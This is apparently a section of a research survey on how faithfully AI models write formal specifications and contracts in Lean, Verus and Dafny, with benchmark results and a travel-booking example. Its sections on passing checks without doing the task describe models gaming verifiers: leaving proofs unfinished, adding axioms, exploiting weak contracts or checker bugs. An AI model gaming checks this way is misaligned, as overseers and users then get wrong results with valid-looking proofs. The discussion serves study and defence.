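Autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into formal statements, has no checker equivalent to the kernel. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIPROVER* that Lean checks a proof against the formal theorem, not against the sentence the theorem is meant to express. Researchers therefore measure a translation's faithfulness indirectly, by running the specification on test cases, trying to prove it equivalent to one an expert wrote, or asking a person or another model to compare it with the original text.

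*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the typical specification faults using a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero, 20 first occurs at position 1. The table shows four ways to get the specification wrong.

| Fault in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It requires each number to be larger than the last | The guarantee doesn't cover this list, because 20 repeats |
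| It doesn't require the list to be sorted | It treats the list 3, 2, 3 as a valid input |
| It has no case for a number that is absent | It rejects the correct answer, −1 |
| It accepts any position that holds the number | It accepts position 3 for the number 20 |

The last fault is the most dangerous for a consumer, because a program that returns the wrong position can then have a valid proof. The second and third faults are more likely to make a correct program fail verification, which draws attention to the mistake.

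Agarwal and colleagues used 581 competition problems for their main test. A specification counted as faithful only if it gave the right verdict on every test case, including inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 77.8 per cent of the problems, other leading models for 51 to 58 per cent, and open models for 21 to 26 per cent. Models often failed to specify problems faithfully even when they could write a correct program for them.

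In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write Lean specifications, which raised its success rate within four tries from 14.3 to 84.3 per cent. A computer cannot directly run a statement such as "no shorter list exists", so their method pairs each specification with a second version that can be run on test cases, and a proof that the two versions agree.

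In the same work, experts reviewed 300 problems whose specifications and programs had all passed the tests and checks by several model judges. They still found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. In nine cases, the two versions of the specification agreed because both contained the same misunderstanding.

### Empty contracts and missing conditions

A contract can also be so weak that it guarantees nothing. If the precondition is "n > 0 and n < 0", no input satisfies it, so every program meets the contract. Every program also meets a contract whose postcondition is "the result is negative or it isn't". A verifier can detect both faults without any information about the author's intent, by trying to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true.

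A missing condition is harder to detect. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract would accept [9]. The program was correct, so it passed verification, and nothing in the verifier's output suggested that the contract was too weak.

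*VerusEval* collected 13,716 files in which models had written a contract, a program and a proof. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3 per cent passed three further checks without a warning. The checks looked for empty contracts, ran test cases, and compared the contract with a reference. Test cases rejected 23.6 per cent of the accepted files, which is fairly strong evidence of error. A warning from the comparison is weaker evidence, because the solver may have failed to prove that two equivalent contracts match, or the reference may be wrong.

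Scores are much lower for research mathematics. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had agents formalize 178 theorems of postgraduate or research level, with their proofs. Lean accepted 61.8 per cent of the best agent's output, but only 11.2 per cent stated the intended theorem. To measure this, the researchers split each intended theorem into simpler consequences that together are equivalent to it. They then checked whether the agent's statement implied each consequence and whether the consequences together implied the statement. This test agreed with expert judgement 98.8 per cent of the time, but it works only if someone has already written the intended theorem correctly.

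Results are better on other collections. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 400 graduate theorems. Of the statements it produced, 89.5 per cent compiled, and two model judges rated 60.5 per cent as faithful. AIProver, used with Claude Code, reached 79.8 per cent on theorems with no public Lean version.

A contract about payments needs far simpler concepts than research mathematics, so the results on programming problems are probably a better guide to it than the 11.2 per cent figure. But those problems have descriptions refined for competitions, which are much more precise than a family's request for "a nice trip to Lisbon in June".

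### A flight and a hotel on different dates

Ciliberto and colleagues mention a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require them to match. Suppose a family wants to spend three nights in Lisbon from 10 June, and a model writes the goal as:

there is a booked flight f, and there is a booked hotel stay h.

The agent books a flight that arrives in Lisbon on 10 June and a hotel in Porto for three nights from 17 June, because that hotel is cheap and well rated. To collect its fee, it must prove the goal, which it can do by naming the two bookings. The budget and the rating rule also hold, so the gate pays the agency for a trip that nobody can use.

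The goal passes both tests for empty contracts because it excludes some situations, such as having no hotel. Comparing it with a correct contract would reveal the fault immediately, but the family does not have one. A test case with mismatched dates would also reveal it, if someone thought to write one.

The obvious repair is to require that the hotel be in the city where the flight lands and that the first night be the date of arrival. This rules out the hotel in Porto and the wrong week. But if the only affordable flight lands at one in the morning on 11 June, the family needs a room for the night that began on 10 June, and the repaired contract requires a stay that begins on the 11th. It would withhold payment from an agent that booked the right room and pay one that left the family without a bed until the afternoon. Someone has to decide what "matching dates" means for a night flight,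 because a proof can't settle that.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without proving what was intended. In Lean, it could leave a step unproved, add a convenient axiom, replace the theorem with an easier one, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial.

Provers now routinely block these tricks. EasyProver freezes everything in the file up to the proof. Serbanuta and colleagues require the theorem and the translated program to remain byte-for-byte identical to the original, and allow only Lean's three standard axioms. They recheck every accepted proof in a fresh copy of the project. In Eureka, a separate tool called Comparator confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses are unchanged. The agent runs in its own container and cannot access Comparator or the stored results.

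Such measures cannot help if the original specification is weak, as a training experiment in Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows. Tan rewarded a model for writing Dafny programs that passed verification, and gave no reward if it altered the contract or switched off the verifier. The average score on unseen tasks, which included partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification, rose from 0.02 to 0.58 out of 1. When Tan read some of the programs, however, it became clear that this rise overstated the model's progress.

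In one task, called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0. This gives the consumer a wrong answer with a valid proof, even though the model did not change the contract. In another task, the contract defined a function that computed the remaining area of a farm and required the result to equal that function's output, so the model called the function. This shortcut defeats the purpose of a training exercise, but a consumer would still get the right area.

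Tan inspected only five of the tasks in detail, so how much of the improvement came from shortcuts is unknown. A language model screened a larger collection of Dafny tasks for faithful, non-trivial contracts and kept just under half of them. Training on these was much harder, and the score on unseen tasks never rose above 0.25. A later version, in which a larger model could read the verifier's errors and try again, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

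A flaw in the checker is another way to pass without a real proof. Freezing the statement and auditing the axioms would not stop a model that found a bug like the one in Lean's kernel in July 2026, and a model that tries thousands of unusual proofs is well placed to find one by accident. Rechecking the proof with a second checker reduces the risk, which gives Lean a practical advantage over Verus for a gate. Serbanuta and colleagues note that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas the result from Verus's solver cannot be rechecked outside Verus.

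### Failures at the edge of the proof

Even a correct proof of a good specification covers only the part of the system that the specification describes. A 2017 study by Pedro Fonseca and others found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Ciliberto and colleagues cite the study as evidence that verified systems fail at their specifications and their connections to outside components.

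Newer projects test this boundary. The VeriContest proofs cover Lean translations of Rust programs, so a translation error could make a proof irrelevant to the program that runs. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the original program's. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent took under 30 minutes to write an interpreter for a simple processor and prove its core correct in Rocq. Software then converted the core to C++ and connected it to ordinary code. The resulting program passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on randomly altered inputs without crashing.

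These results are encouraging, but both projects deal with programs whose correct behaviour anyone can reproduce on a test machine. An agent's gate connects to banks, hotels and mail servers, and nobody can run a bank's payment service 19,555 times with every possible fee to check whether the tool model covers the service's behaviour.

### Testing the proposed remedies

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest three ways to improve contracts: reuse templates that people have reviewed, show the parties examples that the contract would allow, and have a "formalizer" model draft and explain the clauses. They have not tested any of these, but the studies of specifications offer some indirect evidence.

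Review finds some errors that automatic checks miss, as it did in 21 of the 300 *AuXSpec* problems, but it doesn't find all of them. *VerusEval* examined 61 suspicious contracts among its 762 reference contracts and judged 36 to be probably defective. Repairing one of these references made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed the comparison with it. Reusing a template extends such a repair to every contract built on it, but also spreads any error that nobody has noticed.

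Examples chosen by a skilled person are good at exposing faults. Agarwal and colleagues found that inputs competitors had written to break each other's programs revealed errors that the official tests missed. For the travel contract, a tool could look for facts that no clause mentions, such as the hotel's dates, and show the family a trip in which those facts are absurd. A proving service that looks for refutations would not help, because the weak goal contains no false claim. None of these studies tested whether ordinary users would read such an example before signing, or notice the problem if they did.

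Studies of using a second model as a reviewer report seemingly conflicting results. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), people confirmed 67 of 70 statements that a model judge had accepted as faithful. The expert in Zhang and colleagues' study disagreed with only 3 of 138 such verdicts. Yet the judge in Agarwal and colleagues' study missed 26 per cent of the faulty specifications that their tests had caught.

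The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a model writes 100 contracts, of which 10 are wrong, and a judge accepts all the good ones but misses 26 per cent of the bad ones. About 93 contracts pass, and roughly 97 per cent of those are right. The judge scores well on the first measure even though it accepted about a quarter of the bad contracts. A party that wants to get a bad clause accepted can also try several wordings until one passes.

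The quality of a specification also depends on what the formalizer reads. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement together with a faulty program. When the specification wrongly let the program pass, the model had more often copied the program's mistake than written something too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, there were 17 copied mistakes and 12 weak specifications in one setting, and 21 and 13 in another. A formalizer for the family should therefore work from the family's own request, before the agency's agent has proposed a plan. The family also needs its own formalizer, because the agency's might draft clauses that are consistent but favour the agency.

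### What nobody has measured on working agents

Success rates for single specifications are a poor guide to how often a model gets a whole contract right. If a model gets each clause right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-clause contract right only about 60 per cent of the time. Real errors may cluster in the same few contracts, which would raise the figure, but there are no data to calculate the actual rate.

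There is no figure for the share of safe tool calls that an agent can prove safe before its information goes out of date. A trial could record the calls an agent proposes during ordinary work, have experts decide which are safe, and count how many of those get a proof in time and at what cost. To test contracts, researchers would need to start from the vague requests people actually make, have a model draft the clauses, and pay someone to look for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that the requesters would reject. Repeating this trial with and without templates, examples and a second model would show which of them is worth its cost.
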